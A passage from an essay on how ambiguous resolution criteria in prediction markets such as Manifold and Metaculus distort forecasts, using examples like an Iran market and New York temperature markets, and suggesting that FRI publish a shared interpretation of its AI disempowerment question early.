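Her forecast varies sixfold although her beliefs about AI don't change. Real markets have had this problem too. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue mission connected with an F-15E fighter jet did not meet the criteria, but the market resolved yes. The people who had bet on no were reacting sensibly to public information about an ambiguous rule, and their losses don't show that they had misjudged events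 in Iran.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on Manifold, recommends resolving a partly fulfilled prediction to a probability such as 75%. This is fairer to traders than an arbitrary yes or no and preserves more information than voiding the market. A probability suits FRI's purpose less well, because the survey respondents said only how they would react if the question resolved yes.

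The two platforms could also resolve the same event differently. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the example of two markets on the highest temperature in New York, one using a weather station in Central Park and the other a station at LaGuardia Airport. For administrative disempowerment, the difference could come from who resolves the question. Metaculus leaves the decision to its administrators. Manifold, in its *Guidance for running a market*, expects a market's creator to clarify vague criteria, and its moderators let the creator's resolution stand if it can be defended, "even if poorly". If the creator doesn't respond, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading, or the market becomes void.

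Publishing a shared interpretation well before the deadline would make such a split less likely. It would also be better than complaining after the event, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence for objections that nobody raised while the question was open. Voiding should remain the fallback when the interpretation doesn't settle a case, for example because nobody can establish whether the software used a trained model.

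FRI also hopes to follow up with forecasters as questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. To do that, it needs to know what each forecaster thought the question covered. It could ask the eight superforecasters and five experts now, while some may still remember.
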